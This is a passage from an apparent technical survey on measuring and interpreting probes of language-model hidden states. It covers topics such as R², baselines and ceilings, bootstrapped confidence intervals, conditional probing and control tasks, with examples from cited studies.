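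The gap can be large when the test data differ from the training data. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets. They then used linear probes to predict the depth at each token, meaning the number of brackets still open. They tested the probes on sequences like those in training, and also fitted probes on short or shallow sequences and tested them on much longer or deeper ones. The last two columns follow from their figures:

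| Test sequences | r | R² | MSE | Variance of depth | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 22.78 | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 16.14 | 8.1 | 0.14 |

Sharma and colleagues use r as their main measure because the average depth rises from about 1 in the similar sequences to about 5 in the deeper ones, which they say distorts MSE and R². They have a point, since the hidden states may still encode depth when R² is −2.20, and the probe may just need a new scale and offset. But r² is the R² the probe would get with the best scale and offset for the new data, and that is 0.14 for deeper sequences and 0.03 for longer ones. They conclude that the probes preserve the rank ordering of depth on the new sequences, but an r of 0.18 on the longer ones suggests that the probes preserve very little of it there.

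### Absolute error and the median

Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the size of the errors without squaring them, so a few very large errors count for less than in mean squared error. Krishnamachari recommends squared error when large errors are disproportionately bad and absolute error otherwise.

The best constant guess under absolute error is the median. A small increase in the guess raises the error on every example below it and lowers the error on every example above it by the same amount, so the total error is lowest when half the examples are on each side.

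Merzouk and colleagues therefore compare their probes with the median remaining length. Two of their results for Llama-3.1-8B are:

| Dataset | Probe's MAE | Median's MAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting to a given number | 34.4 | 117.8 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 36.6 | 70.2 | 0.52 |

The probes are off by nearly the same number of tokens, but the one for counting removes far more of the baseline error.

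R² can't be calculated from the MAE ratio of 0.52 alone, because it also depends on the shapes of the two error distributions. If the probe's errors have the same distribution as the baseline's, only narrower, the ratio of mean squared errors is 0.52² ≈ 0.27, so R² is about 0.73 rather than 1 − 0.52 = 0.48.

Their comparison is also slightly biased against the probes, which they trained on squared error. This trains a probe to predict the mean, and remaining lengths are usually skewed. If they followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 tokens, always predicting the median would give an MAE of 69 tokens, while always predicting the mean would give 74. A probe with no information would then score 6% worse than the baseline.

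### How many bits a score guarantees

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer mutual information to probe scores. It measures how much the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the target, in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Mutual information is hard to estimate directly for vectors with thousands of entries, but a probe's MSE puts a lower limit on it. Prasad (2010), in *Certain Relations between Mutual Information and Fidelity of Statistical Estimation*, derives the limit from the definition

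information = entropy(y) − entropy(y given the hidden state)

Entropy here is a measure of how uncertain a continuous quantity is. For a given variance v, it is highest for a normal distribution, where it equals ½ log₂(2πe·v). So if the target still has variance v once the hidden state is known, its remaining entropy is at most that. Averaging over hidden states gives at most ½ log₂(2πe × average v), because the logarithm curves downwards. The average of v is the MSE of the best possible predictor, and no actual probe can have a lower expected error. Therefore

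information ≥ entropy(y) − ½ log₂(2πe × MSE)

A uniform target between 0 and 1 has an entropy of zero. With an R² of 0.5 the MSE is 1/24, and the limit is −½ log₂(17.08/24) = 0.25 bits. With an R² of 0.9 it is 1.4 bits. The same R² guarantees different amounts for other distributions:

| R² | Uniform target | Normal target | Exponential target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 bits | 0.50 bits | nothing |
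| 0.75 | 0.75 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.41 bits | 1.66 bits | 1.06 bits |

The probe that could only distinguish shares above one half from shares below it had an R² of 0.75. For that R², the formula gives a lower bound of 0.75 bits, which is consistent with this probe because it has exactly 1 bit of information about the share.

The lower limit is useless when it falls below zero, because information is never negative. This happens when R² is below about 0.30 for a uniform target, or about 0.57 for an exponential one. A poor score therefore doesn't show that the hidden state lacks information. The formula also uses the true expected error, so the researcher has to estimate the MSE on held-out data and allow for its uncertainty.

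### Intervals from whole sequences

A test set of 100 answers with 300 tokens each has 30,000 hidden states, but they are not all independent, because the probe may be wrong about all 300 tokens of an unusual answer. A formula that treats them as independent will produce too narrow a confidence interval around R². Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication. In his example, a million data packets from a single run of a network simulation count as one independent observation.

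The standard remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which treats the whole sequence as the unit:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 100 test sequences at random, with replacement
    keep every token of each sequence drawn
    compute the MSE, the variance and R² from those tokens

report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 values
```

A sequence drawn twice in a resample is counted twice. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method with the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples within each unit.

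The formulas for the standard error of an average over clustered data don't apply directly to R², which depends on a ratio of two averages. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) used a bootstrap over the original examples to handle a similar difficulty with correlations. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that the estimates of the MSE and the variance usually rise and fall together, because both come from the same target values. The variance therefore needs to be recomputed in every bootstrap round, since an interval that held it fixed would miss this relationship.

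Clustering can make confidence intervals much wider. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models on research ideas, used 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. By the usual formula, clusters of m items with correlation ρ widen intervals by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so those figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. With 300 tokens per answer instead of six items per group, the same correlation would make the intervals about four to six times as wide as resampling single tokens would.

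With few independent units, even a correct interval can be very wide. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tested a hidden-state probe on 34 examples, several of which shared problem templates, and resampled the templates. The probe's accuracy was 0.29 higher than that of constant guesses, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.52. Krishnamachari warns that the bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are fewer than about eight units, because so few can't represent the real variation.

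For one long recording, researchers can resample unbroken blocks of time. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), which probes a robot-control model, did this for its R² values and set the block length to the cube root of the number of samples. That gives blocks of 10 for 1,000 samples, regardless of how long correlations last. Krishnamachari advises making the blocks longer than the main correlations, then doubling the length and checking that the confidence interval stays about the same.

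To compare two layers, the researcher should draw the same sequences for both in each round and report an interval for the difference in R². Hard sequences tend to be hard at both layers, so taking the difference cancels much of the variation. The layers' separate intervals may overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero.

All these intervals treat the probe as fixed. Retraining it on different sequences or from a different random initialization would also change the score, and resampling the test set can't measure this variation.

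## What the input already gives away and the best score possible

The realistic range for a probe's R² is rarely zero to one. Simple features of the input often predict the target fairly well without the hidden state. In the trivia and maths example, recognising the dataset was enough for an R² of 0.8. The best possible R² is also below one if the model hasn't received enough information to determine the target, because even a perfect hidden state would then leave some error.

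Suppose a probe for remaining length has an R² of 0.6. If the token's position alone gives 0.55 and the best possible score is 0.95, the hidden state adds little to what position already predicts. If position gives 0.05 and the best possible score is 0.65, the same 0.6 is close to the maximum, and little of it can be explained by position.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg turns this comparison into a formula. The researcher first declares a restricted set of inputs O, such as the token's position. The full input I is everything the model received, including O. For a target T,

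floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains among examples with the same O, and E averages it over all values of O. The floor is therefore the R² of the best possible predictor that sees only O, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible predictor that sees the whole input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe covers:

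normalised score = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the two cases above, the same R² of 0.6 gives normalised scores of 0.125 and 0.92.

A probe can score below the floor if the hidden state has lost some of the information in O or if the probe is poor. The normalised score is then negative. A score below the floor is no evidence that the hidden state contains anything beyond O.

A hidden state is a fixed function of the input, and a probe's prediction is a function of the hidden state, so the prediction is also a function of the input. Among all functions of the input, the conditional mean E[T | I] has the lowest expected squared error, E[Var(T | I)]. This error sets a ceiling on R² that no probe of any size, at any layer, can beat except by luck in a finite test set. This is the data processing inequality again, in terms of R².

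Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove the same limit in terms of mutual information for BERT, an early transformer language model. They also point out that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the sentence could in principle be recovered from them, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about any target as the sentence does. They suggest that probing may not be well grounded at all, since the answer is then the same for every model.

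One solution is to count only the information that a given kind of predictor can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but almost no reader can use it. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information, but it greatly increases the usable information. The layers of a network can also make information more usable without adding any. For linear regression, Xu and colleagues show that usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the target, so a linear probe's R² already measures it.

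With the same weak probe, a hidden state can easily score higher than the raw input, even though it can't beat the best score possible from that input. An estimate of that best score may be much too low if it comes from a weak predictor.

### When the data get worse and the model doesn't

Garg tested the method on the small meta-analysis transformers described earlier, giving them 32 studies at a time. The main target is again log S₁, the logarithm of the studies' total weight, which depends on the hidden variance τ² between the true effects. The declared baseline O is the list of sampling variances, and the full input adds the reported effects, whose spread provides evidence about τ². The data are simulated from known distributions, so Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly by numerical integration.

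The shifted data contain smaller and noisier studies. Sampling variance typically makes up 71% of a study's total variance there, compared with 31% in the original data. For the largest model, which has 794,000 parameters, the averages over five runs are:

| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log S₁ | Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
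| log S₁ | Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| τ² | Original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| τ² | Shifted | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

On unfamiliar data, the R² for log S₁ fell by more than a third, and the model's own prediction error rose twelvefold. The ceiling on R² fell even more steeply, and the share of the headroom that the probe recovered stayed near 0.8. Garg concludes that the data contained less information and that the hidden state did not get worse. Without the ceiling and the headroom share, a reader would probably conclude that the model's internal computation breaks down on unfamiliar data.

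This seems right for the two targets, but it doesn't rule out a fault elsewhere in the model. On the original data, the model's error was only 3% higher than that of an ideal estimator given the true τ². On the shifted data, it was about twice the estimator's. Some of this gap must come from τ² being harder to infer, but Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without being given τ². The model may also be using the information in its hidden states less effectively.

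Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate the ceiling by training the best predictor they can on the full input. If the estimate is too low, the normalised score is too high. In Garg's results, for example, using only linear predictors gives an estimated ceiling of 0.63 for log S₁ on the original data, while the exact ceiling is 0.82. The linear probe's R² of 0.60 then gives a normalised score of 0.95, although the probe recovers less than three quarters of the true headroom. Underestimating the floor also inflates the score.

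### Two ways for the headroom to vanish

The target is T = f(O, Z), where Z is a hidden variable that the model has to infer, and X is the evidence in the input beyond O. In the meta-analysis, Z is τ² and X is the list of reported effects. Garg proves that the headroom can vanish in two ways.

With weak target sensitivity, the target hardly depends on Z, so there is little to gain from inferring it. If changing Z by one unit changes T by at most L, then

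headroom ≤ E[L² × Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

and the floor rises towards the ceiling as L shrinks. This happens to log S₁ when the sampling variances are much larger than τ². The weights 1/(σᵢ² + τ²) are then almost equal to 1/σᵢ², which the baseline already supplies.

With weak identification, T may depend strongly on Z, but the evidence reveals little about it. If T can vary by at most M as Z changes, then

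headroom ≤ M² × (mutual information between X and Z, given O) / (2 × Var(T))

with the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Here the ceiling falls towards the floor.

Remaining length illustrates both the floor and the best possible score. If every answer has exactly 100 tokens, a token's position determines the remaining length, so the floor, which is the score from position alone, is 1 and the hidden state can't improve on it. If lengths vary at random and the text gives no hint of them, the best possible score is the same as the floor.

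In the meta-analysis, the headroom for log S₁ fell from 0.81 to 0.37. The floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling dropped by 0.36, so weak identification caused about four fifths of the loss. Noisier studies are much less informative about τ². If a study's total variance doubles, its Fisher information about τ², a standard measure of how precisely data determine a parameter, drops to a quarter. Garg simulated measurements of gene activity in single cells to vary the two mechanisms separately. The headroom was large only when the target depended strongly on the hidden variable and the evidence also identified that variable well.

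On real data, the floor alone can make raw scores misleading. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity, for a target that combines measurement precision with biological variation between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one set of human blood cells and 0.57 on another. But sequencing depth alone, a technical property of the measurement, gave 0.60 on the first set and only 0.13 on the second. With a ceiling of 0.97 for both sets, the normalised scores were 0.57 and 0.52.

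### Noisy labels

Errors in the target values also lower the best possible score. Suppose a researcher wants to predict how often a model solves each question, and the true success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researcher estimates each rate from 8 sampled answers and reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model generates anything. The hidden state can then contain information about p but not about which samples will happen to succeed.

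- The variance of the true rates is 1/12 = 4/48.
- The sampling noise has an average variance of E[p(1 − p)]/8 = (1/6)/8 = 1/48.
- The variance of the estimated rates is the sum, 5/48.

Even a probe that predicted every true rate perfectly would have an MSE of 1/48 on the estimates, so no probe can exceed an R² of 1 − (1/48)/(5/48) = 0.8. With n samples per question, the limit is n/(n + 2):

| Samples per question | Highest possible R² |
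|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* used five runs per question for its largest model and 50 for the others. If the true rates were uniformly distributed, this difference would bias a comparison of R² against the largest model.

The limit also depends on how widely the true rates vary. If they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, again spread evenly, their variance is 0.0033 and the noise from 8 samples adds a variance of 0.031, so the highest possible R² is about 0.10.

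A researcher who knows the limit can divide the measured R² by it to correct for the noise. In the uniform case, an R² of 0.6 on the estimated rates corresponds to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 on the true ones. Collecting more questions helps the probe learn despite the noise, but only more samples per test question can raise the limit.

Neuroscientists use a similar "noise ceiling", the part of a neural response that stays the same across repeated trials. Garg distinguishes it from the ceiling defined above, which depends on how much the input reveals about the target. Both can apply at once, and if the noise is independent of the input, the highest possible score is the ceiling for the true target multiplied by the limit from label noise.

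That independence can fail unnoticed. In the scGPT study, Garg had to estimate the biological variation from the cells. A predictor that saw the same cells could have reproduced the estimate along with its errors, which would have made the ceiling meaningless. Garg therefore split the cells at random, using one half to estimate the variation and the other half for the inputs.

### How much of a place is in its name

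In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the hidden state at the last token. For places around the world, R² was 0.88 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 with the 70-billion-parameter one. MLP probes with 256 hidden units raised both scores by less than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that language models learn representations of space.

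Garg asked how much of this the spelling of the names could explain. As a baseline, Garg trained several kinds of predictor on counts of every run of two to four characters in each name, using the original training and test sets, and kept the kind that did best on validation data. The best possible score is unknown, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive normalised score.

| Places | Spelling floor | Probe's R² (7B / 70B) | Normalised score (7B / 70B) |
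|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

World and US names reveal a lot on their own, but the hidden states clearly add to it. For New York, in contrast, the larger model's score lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's lies below it. Many of the New York names contain boroughs or numbers, which the probes may have relied on. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, partly because the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on New York. Garg points out that larger models might simply make better use of the cues in the names.

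The floor in the meta-analysis was low because the sampling variances lacked information about τ², whereas the floor of 0.61 here measures usable information, which is what a predictor without an atlas can learn from the probe's training examples. The character counts are usually enough to identify the place, so an ideal predictor with an atlas would score close to 1 from the counts alone. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that learning from embeddings is easier than learning from character or word sequences, although computing an embedding adds no information. The headroom above the floor includes everything the model learned about geography in training.

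A different baseline can therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same probe. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which separate places that share a name, reached 0.79. Barenholtz also tested a predictor that is told the country and always answers with the average coordinates of that country's places. With a ceiling of 1, the published figures imply roughly these scores for Llama-2-7B (the sets of places differ slightly):

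| Declared baseline | Baseline's R² | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Character counts | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Wikipedia entry vectors | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| True country | 0.96 to 0.97 | −2 to −3 |

The Wikipedia vectors have an unfair advantage because they come with the identity of the place, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name. The country baseline has an even bigger advantage, but it shows that an R² of 0.88 requires little more than a good estimate of which country a place is in. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

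Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated this problem. A model might have a separate feature for each country, and the probe could learn the map by assigning coordinates to those features. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training set. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, with 0.5 as chance. Leaving out countries raised the error for Llama-2-7B from 0.07 to 0.17. They call this weak evidence for a spatial representation, which seems fair, since the model could also have features for larger regions.

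Garg recommends declaring the baseline before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several baselines of increasing strength when there is no obvious choice. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. In a model fine-tuned on molecules, across four baselines that used increasingly detailed descriptions of each molecule, the baseline score for one energy level rose from 0.46 to 0.50 and the normalised score fell only from 0.86 to 0.82.

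The normalised score is also unreliable when predictions from the input alone already score close to the best possible. Garg re-examined probes that predict a chat user's education from the conversation. Predicting from the wording alone gave an accuracy of 0.97, and the probe gave 0.96. This difference of about one percentage point becomes a normalised score of −0.24. The raw accuracies are more informative in such cases.

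### Adding the baseline to the probe

Comparing a hidden state's score with a baseline's can hide what the hidden state contributes. Suppose the target is a + b, where a and b are independent and have equal variance. The baseline contains only a, and the hidden state contains only b. Each gives an R² of 0.5, so the difference and the normalised score are both zero, even though the hidden state contains the half of the target that the baseline lacks.

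Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the hidden state together:

conditional gain = R²(baseline + hidden state) − R²(baseline)

In the example, the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Omitting information that the baseline already supplies no longer lowers the hidden state's score.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo and RoBERTa, two older language models, with each word's input embedding as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's score for predicting parts of speech, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information and its second layer had 0.16. With conditional probing, the values were 0.22 and 0.20, so the information lost in the second layer was mostly information that the word itself gives away. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information from context lasted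 into much deeper layers than subtraction suggested.

The conditional gain still needs to be compared with the largest gain possible, or headroom. In the meta-analysis, with linear probes, the gain for log S₁ fell from 0.58 to 0.31 under the shift, but the estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 in both cases, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the hidden state lost half its information.

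*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* uses a variant of the method to predict how a robot's surroundings will change. It compares the best R² from the input embeddings with the best R² from either the activations alone or the activations and embeddings together. This avoids penalising the activations for missing information, but gives them more chances to score higher by luck.

### Removing the baseline from the hidden state

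The alternative is residualising, which subtracts from the hidden state whatever the baseline can predict. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* did this for prompt length. The study probed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 444 programming tasks to predict, before the model wrote any code, whether its first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length was a possible confound because longer prompts might go with harder tasks, and a hidden state could easily reflect prompt length.

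For each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state, the study fitted a straight line to predict it from the number of prompt tokens. It then subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what was left. It refitted the lines on each split's training data so that the test data didn't influence them. *Family lexicon*, a study of how brain activity reflects familiar people and places, follows the same rule when it removes the effect of name length from brain recordings.

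The scores are the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen failed one:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |
| Chance | 0.5 |

Removing the linear effect of length lowered the score by only 0.039, to 0.842. Nonlinear effects of length could remain, but they are unlikely to explain that score, since three nonlinear predictors with all the information about length scored at most 0.657.

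For linear probes scored by R², residualising and conditional probing give the same answer when there is plenty of data. What remains of the hidden state is uncorrelated with the baseline, so its R² adds directly to the baseline's:

R²(residualised hidden state) = R²(baseline + hidden state) − R²(baseline)

Barenholtz's results for Llama-2-7B roughly follow this rule. On the places compared, the hidden state gave an R² of 0.88, and averaged word vectors from two sources gave 0.47 to 0.57. Adding the word vectors to the hidden state raised the score by at most 0.01, so the conditional gain was about 0.3 to 0.4. After removing what the word vectors could predict, the R² was 0.27 to 0.39.

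With an MLP probe, residualising and conditional probing can disagree completely. Suppose prompts are short, medium or long in equal numbers, the target is 1 for medium prompts and 0 for the others, and one entry of the hidden state equals the target. This entry has no linear trend with length, so residualising leaves it unchanged and the probe scores 1. But an MLP given only the prompt length also scores 1, so the conditional gain is zero. Conditional probing is right here, because the hidden state adds no information about the target beyond what length provides.

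The opposite can happen when the target depends on a combination. Let the baseline and the hidden state each contain an independent random sign, +1 or −1, and let the target be their product. Neither predicts the target by itself, so the residualised hidden state scores 0. An MLP that receives both signs can multiply them, and the conditional gain is 1. In this case the hidden state does contain something useful, but only to a predictor that also has the baseline. (The colour of a disc in Othello had a similar structure.)

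A third option is to choose examples so that the baseline no longer predicts the target, for instance by pairing each solved task with a failed one of the same prompt length. *Confounds in neuroimaging* notes that this can mean discarding much of the data and testing a narrower range. The narrower range would also make R² harder to compare.

None of these methods protects against a baseline that is too weak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with stronger baselines, including the question's wording and category. The hidden state added at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise, in predicting whether an answer would be correct. It added 7 points over wording in predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The programming study used tasks of three difficulty levels but never tested how well the level,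 or the wording of the problem, predicts success. Its probe clearly picks up more than prompt length, but much of the rest could still be signs of difficulty that are obvious from the text.

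## Whether the probe reads the quantity or computes it

Even if a hidden state clearly beats every baseline, a flexible probe may have calculated part or all of the target itself from other information in that state. The probe's score would then be weak evidence that the model had calculated the target.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, give an unusually clear example. They studied PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series. Each of its tokens is a patch of 16 consecutive measurements, and the embedding is just a linear map of those 16 numbers plus a term for position. The variance of a patch depends on the squares of the measurements, so the model can't have computed it by this point. Kim and Kim nevertheless trained probes on the embedding to predict which quarter of the range a patch's variance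 falls into. On one dataset, the accuracies in percent were:

| Property of the patch | Linear probe at embedding | Gain from first feed-forward part | MLP probe at embedding | Gain from first feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 38.9 | +34.5 | 99.0 | −0.2 |
| Spectral entropy | 30.2 | +33.2 | 98.5 | −0.3 |
| Rising or falling | 99.6 | −0.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

(Chance is 25% for variance and for spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a signal spreads over frequencies. The feed-forward part is the layer's own MLP.)

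According to Kim and Kim, the MLP probe undoes the embedding, recovers the raw measurements and applies the formula for variance. The linear probe can't do this, so its score rises only once the first layer has processed the patch. They found the same pattern when they used probes to predict the numerical values. At the embedding, a linear probe had an R² of at least 0.98 for the change from the first measurement to the last on all eight datasets, but at most 0.15 for the variance on seven of them. A researcher who used only the MLP probe would conclude that the embedding already encodes variance and that the layers add nothing.

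### Limit the probe, or use the best one?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, respond to this problem by limiting the probe and testing what it can learn on its own. They probed ELMo for the part of speech of each word. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

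| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the random one, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are usually too large. Weight decay and smaller training sets also make the MLP more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, doesn't consistently help.

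Hewitt and Liang also found that the MLP often labelled the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got such words right. They suspect that the MLP picked up signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them, which would mean that the probe computed the wrong label instead of reading it from the hidden state.

Pimentel and colleagues give the opposite advice, which is to use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see probing as a way to estimate how much information the hidden state contains about the target. Their argument uses entropy, but it carries over to squared error. For a target T, a hidden state h and a prediction ŷ, the expected error on new data is

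expected MSE = E[Var(T | h)] + E[(ŷ − E[T | h])²]

The probe's error has two parts. The first is the error that the best possible predictor would still make, and the second is the probe's additional error. Limiting the probe can only increase this additional error, which makes the estimate of the available information worse. On this view, there is no difference between the hidden state encoding the target and the probe learning to compute it.

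Pimentel and colleagues also use a control, but they change the hidden state and leave the targets alone. For instance, they replace the hidden state with the word's identity and measure how much information about its part of speech is lost. They got a higher estimate from BERT than from the control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that controlling the targets and controlling the hidden states are equivalent as long as the control is randomised. The disagreement is therefore about whether to limit the probe.

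The 99% figure is the right kind of measure for how much information PatchTST's embedding contains about variance, because the embedding contains all 16 measurements. The linear probe is a better guide to whether the model has computed the variance yet, since a claim about what the model computes needs a probe with limited capacity. A monitor that predicts answer length should use the best probe available, because it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the calculation.

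Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a case that separates whether information is present from whether a linear readout can recover it. They took the exact state of a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it and applied an invertible nonlinear transformation, which preserved all the information. Linear decoding became poor, while the nonlinear R² stayed at 1.

### Counting the probe's effort in bits

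Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) proposed a measure called description length, which combines how well a probe predicts with how hard the target was to learn. They imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender knows the targets. The sender transmits the targets in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next block. A probe that needs many examples gives a long code even if it eventually becomes accurate. Voita and Titov also used a second code, whose length includes the information in the probe's weights. The two codes agreed, and their results depended less on the probe's settings than accuracy did.

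They worked with categories. For a scalar target with normally distributed errors, a block of n examples on which the probe achieves a given R² saves about

(n/2) × log₂(1 / (1 − R²)) bits

compared with the constant baseline. Suppose two hidden states, A and B, both end up with an R² of 0.9, but the probe learns faster from A:

| Examples already sent | Examples in next block | R² with A | R² with B |
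|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total saving | | 2,490 bits | 1,730 bits |

An ordinary probe trained on the full dataset would score the same on A and B. The code is shorter with A because the probe had less to learn.

There is some evidence that the effort needed to train a probe reflects what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang describe an experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman (2018) in which a probe predicted parts of speech nearly as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. With fewer training examples, the probe did clearly better on the trained network.

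But a short code doesn't prove that the model did the calculation. If a hidden state contains two numbers separately, a probe can learn their sum from few examples, even if the model never adds them. A long code can also have a simple cause, such as a target that accounts for only a small part of the hidden state's variation.

### What shuffled labels test

The most common control for a scalar target is to shuffle the target values among the examples and retrain the probe. On unseen data, the retrained probe should have an R² of about zero, or below zero if it overfits. This is true of a probe of any size, because the shuffled values contain no pattern that carries over to new examples.

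The shuffled-label control therefore can't show whether a probe reads the target or computes it. An MLP scores 0.99 on the true labels and zero on shuffled ones whether it calculates variance from raw measurements or reads a variance the model has already computed. Kim and Kim make this point about their own random-label control. The control's accuracy in PatchTST was between 25.30% and 25.33% at every layer, so subtracting it changed the average gain through the first layer only from 26.71 to 26.70 points.

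Shuffling the labels is a good test for leakage if the researcher shuffles them between whole answers rather than between tokens. In the earlier example of four answers of 100 to 400 tokens, splitting the data by token let the probe identify each answer and reach an R² of 1. If the researcher shuffles the lengths among the answers, so that all tokens of an answer share the same wrong length, the probe can still identify the answer and again scores 1, which reveals the leak. If the researcher instead shuffles the label of every token separately, the control scores zero and doesn't reveal the leak.

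*Refit the Probe* (2026) builds its control by moving whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which preserves the structure within each sequence. This control can legitimately score above chance, because labels at the same position may be similar across sequences. On a bracket-matching task, predicting from position alone gave an accuracy of 0.2423. The control averages were between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while the real probes reached 1.000.

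A researcher can also shuffle only among examples with the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Hidden states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the control, by an average of 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the probes must use something besides position, though they could still be computing the quantity rather than reading it.

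Some papers use the control's error as the yardstick in place of the target's variance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, averages ten shuffles and defines

probe error reduction = 1 − probe error / control error

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider similarly report absolute errors as a percentage of a shuffled control's error. With squared error, the probe error reduction (one minus this ratio) equals R² if the control probe has learned to predict the mean. If the control overfits, the reduction is too high. Suppose overfitting raises the control's MSE to 1.5 times the variance, and the real probe's MSE is 0.6 times the variance. R² is then 0.4, but the probe error reduction is 0.6.

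### What random functions and untrained networks test

Hewitt and Liang's control task differs from shuffling because each word keeps the same random tag throughout. A probe that memorises the tags in training can therefore score well above chance on the test set, provided the same words occur in both sets. For a scalar target, the researcher would give each word a random number drawn from the target's distribution. A high R² then shows that the probe can identify words and memorise a number for each.

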